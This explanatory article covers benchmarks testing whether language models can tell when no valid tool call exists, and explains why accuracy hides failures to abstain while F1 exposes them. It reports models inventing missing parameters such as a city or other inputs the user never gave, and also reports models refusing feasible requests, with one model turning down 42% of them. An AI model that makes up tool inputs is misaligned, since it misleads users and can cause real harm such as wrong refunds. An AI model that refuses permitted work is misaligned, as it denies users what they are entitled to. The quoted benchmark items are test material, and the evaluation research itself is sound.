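# Testing whether language models know when a tool cannot be used: task design, yes/no questions, and accuracy versus F1

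## What is measured when a model is asked whether a tool can be used?

Tool calling, or function calling, lets a language model use an outside program, for instance to look up the weather or issue a refund. The model only produces text, so a developer sends it a list of tools along with the user's message. The model replies either in ordinary prose or with a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The developer's software runs the function and returns the result, which the model uses to write its answer. Most researchers evaluating this skill check whether the model picked the right tool and filled it in correctly. Fewer check whether the model can tell that no correct call exists because a tool or a piece of information is missing. A simple test is to show the model the request and the tools and ask it to answer Yes or No to whether a tool can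 be used.

In OpenAI's *function calling* guide, a tool definition consists of a name (such as get_weather), a description of what the function does and when to use it, and a schema that lists its parameters (the inputs it takes) and marks which are required. Given a question about the weather in Paris, the model can return a call to get_weather with Paris as the location. The application runs the function, gets back 25 degrees, and sends everything to the model again for a final reply. By default, the model can make zero, one or several calls. Developers can switch on a strict mode that makes every call match the schema, but a call with a guessed city can still match it.

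Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* illustrates the problem with a similar weather tool. If a user asks about the weather without naming a place, Claude may fill in New York. According to Anthropic, its Opus models are much more likely to notice that the location is missing and ask for it, while its Sonnet models might ask or infer one.

### Reasons to withhold a call

A model can have good reason not to call a tool in three situations. In one, no listed tool does the job. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a payment task without a payment API. (An API, or application programming interface, is the technical form that most tools take, and many papers use "API" and "tool" interchangeably.) Related tools may be listed, but none can make the payment. The mismatch can be subtle. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) describes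 a model that has access to a database of student records and is asked about the students' grades.

The right tool may also be available when the user has left out a detail it requires, as with the weather question that names no city. Finally, the model may be able to answer without a tool. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* that an agent needs no web search to give the year humans landed on the Moon. A needless call costs money and takes time.

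Missing tools and missing details both affect feasibility, which is whether the listed tools can satisfy the request with the information available. A test case is a feasible item if they can and an infeasible item if they cannot. Whether the model needs a tool is a separate question, and confusing the two can reverse the correct answer. For example, if the Moon question comes with a working web search, the correct answer is Yes when the model is asked whether a tool call could satisfy the request, but No when it is asked whether it needs one. A model that answers one of these questions wrong may have mistaken it for the other.

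Some benchmarks test both whether a model knows what it can do without a tool and whether it understands the tool description. *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces one in which the model sees a query and a single tool and must decide whether it needs that tool. For 500 queries, the tool is relevant and necessary. For another 500, the model can manage without a tool, and for another 500, it needs a tool but the one offered is irrelevant. The correct answer is "no" for both of the last two groups, so overall accuracy combines the two abilities.

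Ross and colleagues avoided the overlap by keeping only questions that require a tool, such as those about real-time information, so any direct answer is made up. Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, tested need with separate control tasks that come with tools but that the model should answer directly. On these tasks, the scores of Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are about the same size, differed by 89 percentage points. If one score combined such tasks with feasibility questions, a gap that large could outweigh any difference in how well two models judge feasibility.

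### The yes/no task

*Can Tool-augmented Large Language Models be Aware of Incomplete Conditions?* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) tests only whether a model can judge if an API call is feasible. The model receives a conversation between a user and an assistant, and a list of the available APIs with their descriptions and parameters. The prompt instructs it to assess whether the current information is enough to generate the API calls, using only the listed APIs. The prompt ends with the question "Can you address the user's request by making an API call now?" and an instruction to answer Yes or No.

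The items come from two existing collections, API-Bank and ToolBench. Every request in them has a suitable tool and includes all the details the tool requires, so the correct answer is Yes. Yang and colleagues also made altered copies for which the correct answer is No, either by replacing the relevant tool with a similar but unsuitable one or by removing an essential detail from the user's request.

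One of the API-Bank items concerns an alarm clock:

| | Original item | Altered item |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Check my alarm for 20 March 2023 at 6:30 a.m. | The same |
| Details the user supplies | Email address, username, password | Email address, username |
| Tools and their inputs | GetUserToken (username, password); QueryAlarm (token, time) | The same |
| Correct answer | Yes | No |

To read the alarm, the model must make two calls. GetUserToken takes a username and password and returns a token, a string that identifies the user to the system. QueryAlarm requires that token, so the model cannot look up the alarm without the password. The user does give an email address, but neither tool accepts it. Everything else in the two versions is identical, including the tools, whose names match the request well. A model that relied on that match would answer Yes to both.

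Because the question asks whether a tool can be used "now", No can mean two different things. In the altered alarm item, it means "not yet", since the assistant could ask for the password and then make the call. When the only suitable tool is absent, it means that the assistant cannot do the task at all with the tools listed. The two cases call for different replies to the user, but the yes/no format records the same answer for both. Ross and colleagues separate them by letting the model choose among four responses: a tool call, a follow-up question, an admission that it cannot answer, and a direct answer.

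Models also sometimes answer No correctly in the yes/no task without finding the actual gap. Yang and colleagues asked models to explain their correct No answers and used GPT-4 to judge the explanations. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave a valid explanation for 85% of 182 items with a swapped tool, but for only 48% of 52 items with a missing detail. Its usual mistake on items with a missing detail was to claim that no suitable tool existed when one did. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators on only 82% of a sample of 100, but the difference between the two kinds of item is too large to be due to judging errors alone.

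The model does not call any tools during the test. Yang and colleagues ask the question before any call because a wrong call can itself create safety or security risks. The answer is therefore a judgement about a possible call, and it may not match what the model does with live tools.

### Four outcomes and the scores built on them

Each item is either feasible or infeasible, and the model answers Yes or No, so there are four possible outcomes. Answering No counts as abstention (withholding the tool call). The table below shows invented results for 100 items, 40 of them infeasible.

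| | Model answers No | Model answers Yes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible item | 24 correct abstentions | 16 missed abstentions | 40 |
| Feasible item | 6 false abstentions | 54 correct Yes answers | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

A missed abstention is a Yes on an infeasible item, and a false abstention is a No on a feasible one. To compute precision, recall and F1, an evaluator must first choose a positive class, the answer whose detection the scores describe. Yang and colleagues chose No. Calling No the positive answer follows medical usage, where a positive result means that the test found the disease, because the aim here is to find infeasible requests. The 24 correct abstentions are then true positives, the 16 missed abstentions are false negatives, the 6 false abstentions are false positives, and the 54 correct Yes answers are true negatives.

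Accuracy is the share of all items that the model gets right:

(24 + 54) / 100 = 78%

Precision is the share of the model's No answers that are correct. It drops when the model turns down requests that the tools could have met:

24 / (24 + 6) = 80%

Recall is the share of infeasible items on which the model answers No, which makes it the abstention recall. It drops when the model overlooks a missing tool or detail:

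24 / (24 + 16) = 60%

F1 combines precision and recall through their harmonic mean:

2 × 0.80 × 0.60 / (0.80 + 0.60) = 0.69, or 69%

The ordinary average of 80% and 60% is 70%, so the choice of mean hardly matters here, but it matters a great deal when precision and recall are far apart. If a model answers No just once in the 100 items, and correctly, its precision is 100% and its recall is 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The ordinary average would be 51%, whereas F1 is about 5%. To get a high F1, a model has to find most of the infeasible items and be right most of the time when it answers No.

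Other papers use different names for the same cells. Cheng and colleagues require a model to judge whether a task is feasible before starting it, and to issue a stop signal if the tools are lacking. They report a false continue rate, the share of infeasible tasks on which the model fails to stop. This equals 100% minus the abstention recall, so it would be 40% for the invented model above. Averaged over four datasets, the rate ranged from 23.5% for GPT-5.5 to 73.9% for Qwen3.5-9B among the nine models they tested. The rate covers only infeasible tasks, so a model that stopped at every task would get a perfect score of 0%. The counterpart for feasible items is the false-abstention rate, the share on which the model answers No. In the table, this is 6 of 60, or 10%.

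### What each error costs

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on the failures of tool-using models, cites a study in which models tended to make up plausible values for missing parameters instead of asking the user. How much harm this does depends on the tool. Refunding the wrong order is more serious than looking up the weather for the wrong city, because it moves real money.

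A tool call can succeed without an error message even when it contains invented information that the user never gave. Yang and colleagues showed models the results of such calls and asked whether they could now answer the user properly. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were better at recognising the problem, but GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini often missed it. So a model that fails to notice missing information before a call may also fail to notice it afterwards, when the result looks fine.

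When the tool itself is missing, much of the harm may be wasted work, because an agent can keep reasoning and trying other tools long after the task has become impossible. In Cheng and colleagues' payment example, stopping early cost less than a tenth as much as continuing until the task failed.

A false abstention does no damage through a tool, but the user misses out on something the system could have done. The model may refuse, or ask for a detail the user has already supplied. One unnecessary question is a minor inconvenience, but tools are of little use in a system that often turns down feasible requests. When Ross and colleagues trained models to hold back, they included extra examples of correct tool calls in one of their training sets to keep the models from becoming too conservative. The concern was justified, since adding their examples to the ordinary fine-tuning of a model with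 4 billion parameters raised its accuracy on their own benchmark from 47.8% to 67.8% but lowered its score on a separate test of making correct calls from 57.9% to 51.7%.

Changes that involve no training can also trade one error for the other. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026), letting the model reason before it acted nearly eliminated unwarranted calls but made it miss more warranted ones, whichever prompt style the researchers used. Accuracy weights the two errors equally, which is reasonable for a weather service but doubtful for a tool that issues refunds.

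## How are test items built whose correct answer is No?

Existing collections of tool-use tasks contain plenty of Yes items, but No items usually have to come from elsewhere. Experts can write them by hand, which is slow. Several recent benchmarks instead take a solvable item and remove a tool or a piece of information. If the missing part was essential, the correct answer changes from Yes to No. But many requests have more than one solution, so an item can still be solvable after an edit that seems to make it impossible.

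### Swapping a tool or deleting a detail

Yang and colleagues started with 450 items from API-Bank, which has 73 APIs, and 764 from ToolBench, which draws on about 16,000 APIs from an online marketplace.

To swap a tool, they joined each API's name and description and ran the text through a sentence encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two vectors a and b match:

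cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity divides the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths, so it is 1 when they point the same way. Yang and colleagues replaced the API that a request needed with one of its closest neighbours. In one item, the user asks for the price of a stock on a particular date. The original tool looks up stock prices, and the replacement looks up a user's account balance. Both tools concern money, but the replacement doesn't help with the request.

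GPT-4 made the deletions. It was given the conversation and the API descriptions and prompted to work out which details the API needs, write down its reasoning, and then remove one of those details while keeping the conversation natural and otherwise unchanged. In a typical result, a user asks how many pages of a company website Google has indexed but no longer gives the site's address, the tool's only required input.

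Both kinds of edit often failed. In one item, a user building a database needed unique identifiers for its entries, and the original tools could generate UUIDs, a standard kind of random identifier. The search for a similar tool found another UUID generator from a different provider, so the request was still feasible and the correct answer remained Yes. This risk is built into the method, because a closer replacement makes a harder item but is also more likely to do the same job as the original.

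In another failed swap, a user who has just looked up "plethora" asks for synonyms, and a search engine replaces the dictionary. The swap fails because the search engine could also find synonyms, and the earlier dictionary result, still in the conversation, already lists several.

In one failed deletion, GPT-4 removed the number from a request for 50 document identifiers. The number is optional and defaults to 20, so the call would still work. In another, the user wants news about sustainable development and the assistant asks for a keyword. GPT-4 replaced the user's answer with "Can you help me find information?" This makes no sense as a reply, and the user's first message still gives the topic.

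Two authors therefore read every altered item independently and discussed their disagreements. They discarded swaps when any listed tool could still meet the request. They discarded deletions when the missing detail was not essential, when the user had made other requests that were still feasible, or when the conversation had become unnatural.

| | API-Bank | ToolBench | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
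| Original items | 450 | 764 | 1,214 |
| Kept with a swapped tool | 423 | 477 | 900 |
| Kept with a missing detail | 304 | 406 | 710 |

If both edits were tried on every original, about a quarter of the swaps and two fifths of the deletions failed. Swaps failed much more often on ToolBench (38%) than on API-Bank (6%), possibly because a marketplace with thousands of APIs is likely to have several that do the same thing.

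### Removing the tools that every successful run used

Cheng and colleagues object that replacing a tool with a similar one does not show that the original was indispensable. Their method, FeasiGen, runs agents on the task to look for indispensable tools. They had GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 attempt each task with its full set of tools, and kept the records of successful runs.

Let Tᵢ be the tools available for task i, and let Sᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ be the set of tools that agent j used when it succeeded. The critical tools Cᵢ are those that appear in every successful run:

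Cᵢ = Sᵢ⁽¹⁾ ∩ Sᵢ⁽²⁾ ∩ … ∩ Sᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾

FeasiGen then removes them, which leaves the reduced set

Tᵢ′ = Tᵢ \ Cᵢ

Suppose three agents each book a flight. The first searches for flights, checks the weather and books. The second searches and books. The third searches, looks up the customer's profile and books. FeasiGen would remove the search and booking tools, because all three agents used them, and leave the weather and profile tools in place.

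Cheng and colleagues applied the method to four collections. The largest is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) describe as the de facto standard for evaluating function calls. The others include StableToolBench, a more reproducible version of ToolBench, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for shops and airlines.

| Collection | Original tasks | Infeasible tasks produced | Yield |
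|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 1,453 | 445 | 31% |
| StableToolBench | 500 | 300 | 60% |
| API-Bank | 209 | 184 | 88% |
| τ-bench | 165 | 107 | 65% |
| Total | 2,327 | 1,036 | 45% |

The yield is below half because Cheng and colleagues kept a task only if all the models completed it and shared the same critical tools. The infeasible tasks therefore come from tasks that strong models can solve, while the full set of originals includes many harder ones. Comparing the two sets mixes the effect of feasibility with that of difficulty.

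The τ-bench figure is also puzzling. GPT-5.5 completed only 19% of the originals when Cheng and colleagues later tested it, yet 65% had supposedly met the requirement that every model succeed. The earlier runs presumably differed, perhaps in the prompt, the number of attempts or the standard of success.

Two annotators experienced in building agents checked a sample of 283 infeasible tasks, drawn from each collection in proportion to its size. For each task, they judged whether any remaining tool could replace the missing ones. They agreed on 95.8% of the sample and settled the other 12 cases by discussion. They confirmed 268 tasks as infeasible, or 94.7% (95% confidence interval 91.4% to 96.8%).

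The annotators scored only 0.66 out of 1 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. This is less worrying than it looks because nearly every item has the same label. Annotators would then agree most of the time by chance, so kappa can be low even if they rarely disagree. A more serious concern is that annotators have to think of a workaround to reject an item. If they overlook one, they confirm a wrong label, so the true error rate may be somewhat higher than 5.3%.

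The 15 tasks that failed the check show where the method goes wrong:

- In eight, another tool could do the same job. For instance, FeasiGen removed API-Bank's dictionary but left a wiki and a search engine. Yang and colleagues' edit to the "plethora" conversation failed for the same reason.
- In two, both from τ-bench, the missing tool would have fetched something the user had already provided. One such tool finds a customer's ID from an email address, but the request already contained the ID.
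- In the other five, the annotators gave no clear reason.

The first two causes both arise because the intersection contains every tool that all the agents used, and the task may not require all of them. If three agents all use the dictionary, FeasiGen treats it as critical even though a fourth might have used the search engine instead. Adding more varied agents would catch some of these cases, but it would also lower the yield, because a task produces no item when its solutions share no tool.

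The method needs a closed tool set, meaning a fixed list of everything the agent can use. An agent that can browse the web, install software or search a marketplace for new APIs might find a replacement for the missing tool, which would make the task feasible. Yang and colleagues' labels depend on the same condition, which is why their prompt forbids the use of any API outside the list. Neither set of labels applies directly to an agent with open-ended access to tools. FeasiGen also makes only one kind of infeasible item, since it removes tools but never removes details from the request.

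### Checking both versions of an item

An edited item is a poor test if the original did not work either. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks for this in an automatic pipeline, which produced 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has one version that the agent should carry out and one that it should not. The two differ by a single change to the user's instruction, the tools or the simulated environment, such as one field in a database. The pipeline runs the planned sequence of tool calls for the feasible version and discards the pair if any part fails. For the other version, a critic searches for reasons the agent could go ahead after all. The critic is a language model from a different family than the one that wrote the task. A critic of this kind might well have caught the second UUID generator.

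Three people then rated a sample of 100 pairs and judged 94%, 96% and 98% of them well designed. In 166 of the 263 pairs, the problem is visible from the start. The other 97 would not suit a yes/no test that asks its question before any tool call, because the model could not yet know about the problem. It appears only after the agent has started calling tools, for example when one of them breaks.

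Using a different model family for the critic also helps because a model may find it easier to spot gaps it created itself. GPT-4 was tested on deletions it had written for Yang and colleagues, but there is little sign that this helped it much. It scored only 57% on the ToolBench deletions, where guessing would give 50%.

Comparing the two versions word for word is an easier check. BFCL includes multi-turn conversations, some of which also have an edited version that lacks a function or a value at one turn. In *Asking Earns Nothing*, Liu and Han (2026) compared 380 of these edited conversations with their originals and found unintended differences in 15 pairs, either in the expected tool calls or in the earlier dialogue. They then examined the labels of 231 pairs by hand and rejected eight.

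Of the 223 pairs that remained, 27 contain a request with several steps, some of which do not depend on the missing piece. For example, a user might ask the assistant to move a file and post a message about it without saying where to post, and the assistant could still move the file. Such an item has no clear yes/no label, because "Can you address the user's request?" could mean all of the request or some of it. An evaluator can leave these items out, as Yang and colleagues did when part of a request could still be done after the edit, or reword the question to ask about the whole request.

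### How close the wrong tool is

Infeasible items vary widely in difficulty. BFCL has 240 "irrelevance" items, in which the model sees a question and a tool it should not call. In some, the mismatch is obvious. A question about the ingredients for lasagna comes with a tool for flight times, and a request for the fastest route from New York to Boston comes with one that lists prime numbers. In others, the mismatch is much subtler. One question asks for the root of a linear equation, but the tool finds the roots of quadratic equations. Another asks for the closest integer to 30, but the tool finds the closest prime.

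Ross and colleagues consider the set's tools often largely unrelated to the question, so they built When2Call around closer mismatches. But according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a function with a plausible name is always present. Judging by its items, the set contains both kinds of mismatch, so a model can score high without being good at the difficult cases.

Models' mistakes support this. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) compares three models, each fine-tuned on a different collection of tool-calling examples. The models made 17, 11 and 6 unwarranted calls on the 240 items. In every case, the tool's name or parameters overlapped with the question. For instance, one model called a tool that searches for lawsuits when asked about traffic laws in Texas. The models' scores of 93%, 95% and 97.5% therefore differ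 only because of a small number of near misses.

Training experiments also suggest that a model can learn to say No when no listed tool looks relevant without learning to read a relevant-looking description critically. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, researchers fine-tuned a small model in a simulated workplace. The training included requests that needed no tool, but no near misses, in which a tool looks suitable but is not. The model then did worse on BFCL's irrelevance items than before training. Adding examples in which the right tool was absent did not help, and on a second group of irrelevance items the share of correct refusals fell from 74.4% to 66.4%. Training on near misses raised the score from 75.0% to 89.6%, level with the original model.

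Items with a missing detail are always near misses, because the right tool is available and only an input is missing. For items with a missing tool, the builder can choose the difficulty. One option is to make several versions of the same item, using the closest unsuitable tool, a more distant one and a random one, and report abstention recall separately for each type of version. An average over an unknown mixture is hard to interpret, and it can rise because the builder added more easy items.

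### Traces of the edit

An edit can make the answer easy to guess. In one of Yang and colleagues' items with a missing detail, the assistant asks which symptom to look up and the user replies, "I prefer not to specify right now." A model can guess from this reply that something is missing, almost without reading the tool list. In one of their tool swaps, the user asks for the contents of a web page and names the API to use. Once the swap replaces that API, a model can answer correctly by searching the list for its name.

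The tool list can also reveal that an item was altered. In the UUID example, both original functions came from one package, but their replacements came from two unrelated ones. That item was rejected, but the same pattern could appear in items that were kept. FeasiGen removes tools without adding any, so the infeasible version of a task always has a shorter list. Where many tasks share the same list, a model trained on the full list could detect that a tool is missing.

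Evaluators can look for such shortcuts with a simple text-only classifier, such as logistic regression on word counts, which predicts the label from an item's words but cannot judge feasibility. They train it on some of the items and test it on the rest, keeping both versions of each original request in the same set so that the classifier is not tested on a request it saw in training.

The trick is to show the classifier only half of each item. Whether a request is feasible depends on how it fits the tools, so neither half should reveal the label by itself. Which half to use depends on the edit:

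| Edit | Classifier sees the request only | Classifier sees the tools only |
|---|---|---|
| Tool swapped or removed | Always 50% | Above 50% if the edit left traces |
| Detail deleted | Above 50% if the edit left traces | Always 50% |

The entries of 50% follow from the construction. A swap leaves the request unchanged, so a classifier that sees only the request must give the same answer to both versions and will be right about exactly one. Only the other two entries are informative. On 400 test items, the standard error of a score at chance level is about 2.5 percentage points, so a score of 60% would be strong evidence of a trace.

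A third classifier uses only the number of words the two halves share. If it predicts the label well, the items are too easy to show that a model has understood what the tools do. They are not necessarily faulty, since a real mismatch often shows up in the vocabulary.

The classifier can show that a shortcut exists, but not that the tested model used it. The classifier learns from labelled examples which traces go with No, whereas a model tested without any training on the items has had no such examples. The risk that a model uses the shortcut is greatest when it has been fine-tuned on items made by the same method. A classifier score near 50% does not rule out shortcuts, because a large model may detect patterns that word counts miss.

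The best remedy is to edit the feasible items as well. If the builder removes an unneeded tool from some of them and an optional detail from others, a model can no longer infer No from a shorter list or a vaguer request. Yang and colleagues rejected an item they could have used this way, the request for document identifiers with the number removed. Its correct answer is Yes, so they could have kept it under that label.

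### The ceiling set by wrong labels

Even careful checking leaves some items with the wrong label, and this limits the score that any honest judge can reach. Suppose that out of N items labelled infeasible, a share e is in fact feasible. A perfect judge answers No to the (1 − e)N items that really are infeasible. It answers Yes to the other eN, and the scorer counts each of these as a missed abstention. Its abstention recall is therefore

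(1 − e)N / N = 1 − e

For FeasiGen, the human check gives e = 15/283, or 5.3%, so the ceiling is 94.7%, though it could be between 91.4% and 96.8% given the uncertainty in the check. A model can exceed the ceiling only by answering No to requests that the tools could have met, so a model that scores 99% may well be a worse judge than one that scores 94%.

Wrong labels also lower the scores of imperfect models. Let r be a model's true abstention recall, and let f be the share of mislabelled items on which it wrongly says No. The recall that the evaluator observes is

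(1 − e)r + ef

With r = 80%, f = 10% and e = 5.3%, this comes to 76.3%. The loss is e(r − f), or 3.7 points here. It grows as the model gets better, so the test understates the gap between a good model and a mediocre one.

F1 falls less, because a perfect judge still has a precision of 100% if all the feasible items are labelled correctly. Its F1 is then 2(1 − e)/(2 − e), which is 97.3% for the same error rate. If a share g of the items labelled feasible cannot in fact be satisfied, a perfect judge will have a false-abstention rate of g. Running the feasible version, as the AgentAbstain pipeline does, guards against this.

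For many test sets, nobody knows e. One version of BFCL's irrelevance set includes the question "What's the penalty for burglary in California?" along with a tool that retrieves penalties by crime and state. The model should call the tool, but the reference answer is no call. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 496 results from four tool-calling benchmarks, including BFCL. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 18.5% of them. Some of these disagreements came from wrong reference answers, but others came from faults such as scoring rules that reject valid solutions, so the figure is not an estimate of e.

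Yang and colleagues gave 180 of their API-Bank items to nine people with relevant academic backgrounds, whose answers matched the labels only 81% of the time. Some of the labels may be wrong, but many of the mismatches are probably mistakes by the participants, since GPT-4 matched the labels on 88% to 89% of the API-Bank items.

A strong model can help find wrong labels, because most mislabelled items will appear among its apparent mistakes. Suppose 1,000 items are labelled infeasible but 53 are actually feasible, and the model answers Yes to 90% of feasible items (r) and 10% of infeasible ones (f). It will then answer Yes to about 95 of the 947 truly infeasible items and about 48 of the 53 mislabelled ones. A person who rereads those 143 items, a seventh of the total, will find about 90% of the wrong labels. The model said No to the remaining few, which matches their wrong labels, so it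 is worth checking a random sample of its "correct" answers as well.

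## How can accuracy hide a failure to abstain?

On a test with equal numbers of feasible and infeasible items, a model that always answers Yes gets 50% accuracy but identifies none of the items with a missing tool or detail. A model that answers by coin flip also gets about 50%, but it identifies about half of the infeasible items. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two models, and scores a little above 50% are just as ambiguous.

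Yang and colleagues reported both accuracy and F1, treating No as the positive class. The two scores differ most on the ToolBench items with a deleted detail. The test included both the altered requests and their originals, with no worked examples in the prompt. Phi-3 small scored 49.94% on accuracy and 0.51% on F1. GPT-4 scored 57.05% and 27.19%, and GPT-4o scored 74.51% and 70.90%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their results illustrate how the scores work rather than how well current models perform.

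Phi-3 small and GPT-4 are both about as accurate as a coin flip. But their F1 scores are far below the roughly 50% that a coin flip would get, which suggests that they answered Yes almost every time rather than guessing.

### Recovering the counts from two scores

The table of four outcomes, also called a confusion matrix, would show whether accuracy is hiding a failure to abstain, but authors rarely print it, as Fazekas and Kovács (2023) note in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*. They add that once the numbers of positive and negative items are known, only two of the four cells can vary independently, so two scores are often enough to recover the whole table. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019) tried this on 2,456 published results, and about two thirds of them contained enough information.

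Accuracy and F1 are enough here. Let A be accuracy and p the infeasible share. Let t, m and f be the correct, missed and false abstentions, each as a share of all items. Precision is t / (t + f) and recall is t / (t + m), so their harmonic mean simplifies to

F1 = 2t / (2t + m + f)

Every error is either a missed or a false abstention, so m + f = 1 − A. Substituting this and solving for t gives

t = F1 × (1 − A) / (2 × (1 − F1))

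Dividing t by p gives the abstention recall. The false abstentions are the errors that remain after subtracting the missed ones:

f = (1 − A) − (p − t)

For GPT-4, the first formula gives

t = 0.2719 × 0.4295 / (2 × 0.7281) = 0.080

So correct abstentions made up 8.0% of all items. About half the items were infeasible, which puts GPT-4's abstention recall at only 16%.

Turning these shares into counts requires the number of items, which the paper does not state for this test. It lists 406 altered ToolBench items with a missing detail, but all 20 accuracies it reports for them match whole numbers of correct answers out of 773. The test therefore seems to have used 773 items, presumably 387 infeasible and 386 feasible. If the extra item was a feasible one, the counts below change by at most one. The reconstructed table for GPT-4 is:

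| | GPT-4 answers No | GPT-4 answers Yes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible item | 62 | 325 | 387 |
| Feasible item | 7 | 379 | 386 |
| Total | 69 | 704 | 773 |

These counts are reconstructed from the published scores, and few other counts would fit those scores. An accuracy of 57.05% means 441 right answers and 332 wrong ones. With 332 errors, 61 correct abstentions would give an F1 of 26.87% and 63 would give 27.51%, so only 62 matches the reported 27.19%. If the paper had rounded both scores to whole percentages, anything from 60 to 63 correct abstentions and from 2 to 12 false ones would have been possible.

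The yes-ratio, the proportion of all items on which the model answers Yes, is a separate check. In the reconstruction it is 704 / 773, or 91.07%. Yang and colleagues report 91.09%, a difference of less than one item.

This check also supports the assumption that the test was balanced. If Y is the yes-ratio, the share of No answers is 1 − Y, which must equal t + f. Substituting the formula for f and solving for p gives

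p = 2t + (1 − A) − (1 − Y)

With GPT-4's published scores, p comes to 50.1%.

The same arithmetic can show that an assumption is wrong. On the API-Bank items with a missing detail, Phi-3 small had an accuracy of 51.95% and an F1 of 4.07%. If exactly half of those items were infeasible, f would be −0.9%, which is impossible. At most 49.1% of the items can have been infeasible, so a model that always answered Yes would have had an accuracy of at least 50.9%. Fazekas and Kovács use impossible results like this to detect errors in published scores or in the assumed test design.

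### Why the correct Yes answers hide the missed abstentions

Applying the formulas to the other zero-shot results on the same ToolBench items gives the following counts. The last two columns are reconstructed.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Correct abstentions (of 387) | False abstentions (of 386) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 small | 49.94% | 0.51% | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.19% | 5.41% | 11 (2.8%) | 9 (2.3%) |
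| Qwen2 7B | 51.10% | 10.85% | 23 (5.9%) | 14 (3.6%) |
| GPT-4 | 57.05% | 27.19% | 62 (16.0%) | 7 (1.8%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 57.57% | 35.18% | 89 (23.0%) | 30 (7.8%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.54% | 74.94% | 329 (85.0%) | 162 (42.0%) |
| GPT-4o | 74.51% | 70.90% | 240 (62.0%) | 50 (13.0%) |

Accuracy counts correct Yes and correct No answers together, so a near-perfect result on one kind of item can make up for near-total failure on the other. Phi-3 small correctly answered No to only one of 387 infeasible items, but it still got half the test right because it answered Yes to nearly all the feasible ones. GPT-4 got 441 items right, of which 379 were Yes answers to feasible items and only 62 were No answers to infeasible ones.

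Let R be the abstention recall and F the false-abstention rate. Then

A = p × R + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

On a balanced test, this becomes

A = 50% + (R − F) / 2

When half the requests in a test are infeasible, a model that never refuses a feasible request scores 50% even if it never abstains. Each point of abstention recall then adds half a point of accuracy. The model scores 60% if it catches a fifth of the infeasible requests, and it can score 75% while missing half of them.

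A model that rarely abstains and a model that usually abstains can both have an accuracy in the fifties. For example, a model could score 57% by catching 14% of the infeasible items and refusing no feasible ones, or by catching all the infeasible items but also refusing 86% of the feasible ones. F1 would be about 25% for the first model and 70% for the second.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini are a less extreme example. GPT-4o mini correctly flagged 27 more infeasible items than GPT-4 but wrongly refused 23 more feasible ones, so it got only four more items right overall. A developer choosing a model for a payment tool would want to know about both differences, but accuracy shows only the net difference.

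F1 does not count correct Yes answers, so easy feasible items cannot raise it. But a model can refuse too often and still have a high F1. Llama 3.1 70B has the highest F1 in the table, even though it refused 42% of the requests it could have met.

Even without F1, the yes-ratio can expose a model that hardly ever abstains. The correct abstentions cannot outnumber the model's No answers, so

R ≤ (1 − Y) / p

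On these ToolBench items, GPT-3.5-Turbo had a yes-ratio of 97.65%, so its abstention recall on a balanced test could be at most 4.7%. The limit for GPT-4 is 17.8%, slightly above its reconstructed recall of 16.0%. A yes-ratio near 50% is less informative, because random guessing would also produce it. GPT-4's yes-ratio on the API-Bank items with a missing detail was 50.49%, and only its accuracy of about 89% shows that most of those answers were right.

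### Averages and newer models

A respectable average over several test sets can also hide a failure on one of them. In the first version of their paper, from 2024, Yang and colleagues reported an overall accuracy of 73.21% for GPT-4 on items with a missing detail, the simple average of 89.33% on API-Bank and 57.09% on ToolBench. (The revised paper gives a slightly different ToolBench figure.) GPT-4 caught roughly 89% of the infeasible items in API-Bank but only 16% in ToolBench.

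The recovery formula does not work on averages like these. The overall F1 was 58.20%, and putting the two averages into the formula gives an abstention recall of 37%. Calculating recall separately for each collection and then averaging gives about 52%. The formula needs an accuracy and an F1 from the same set of answers, and the F1 must be for the No class alone, not averaged over both classes.

Newer models can also look alike on a combined score while making different errors. For the AgentAbstain benchmark, Liu and colleagues ran 17 models as agents in simulated environments with working tools. The models passed an average of 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out but only 59.1% of those they should have declined. Averaging the two rates for each model gives the accuracy it would have on a balanced test:

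| Model | Tasks to carry out | Tasks to decline | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 67.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 have nearly the same average score, but Gemini failed 35% of the tasks it should have declined and Claude failed 21%. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 68% even though it failed more than half of the tasks it should have declined. Liu and colleagues also failed agents that stopped without explaining why, so not every failure was a harmful action.

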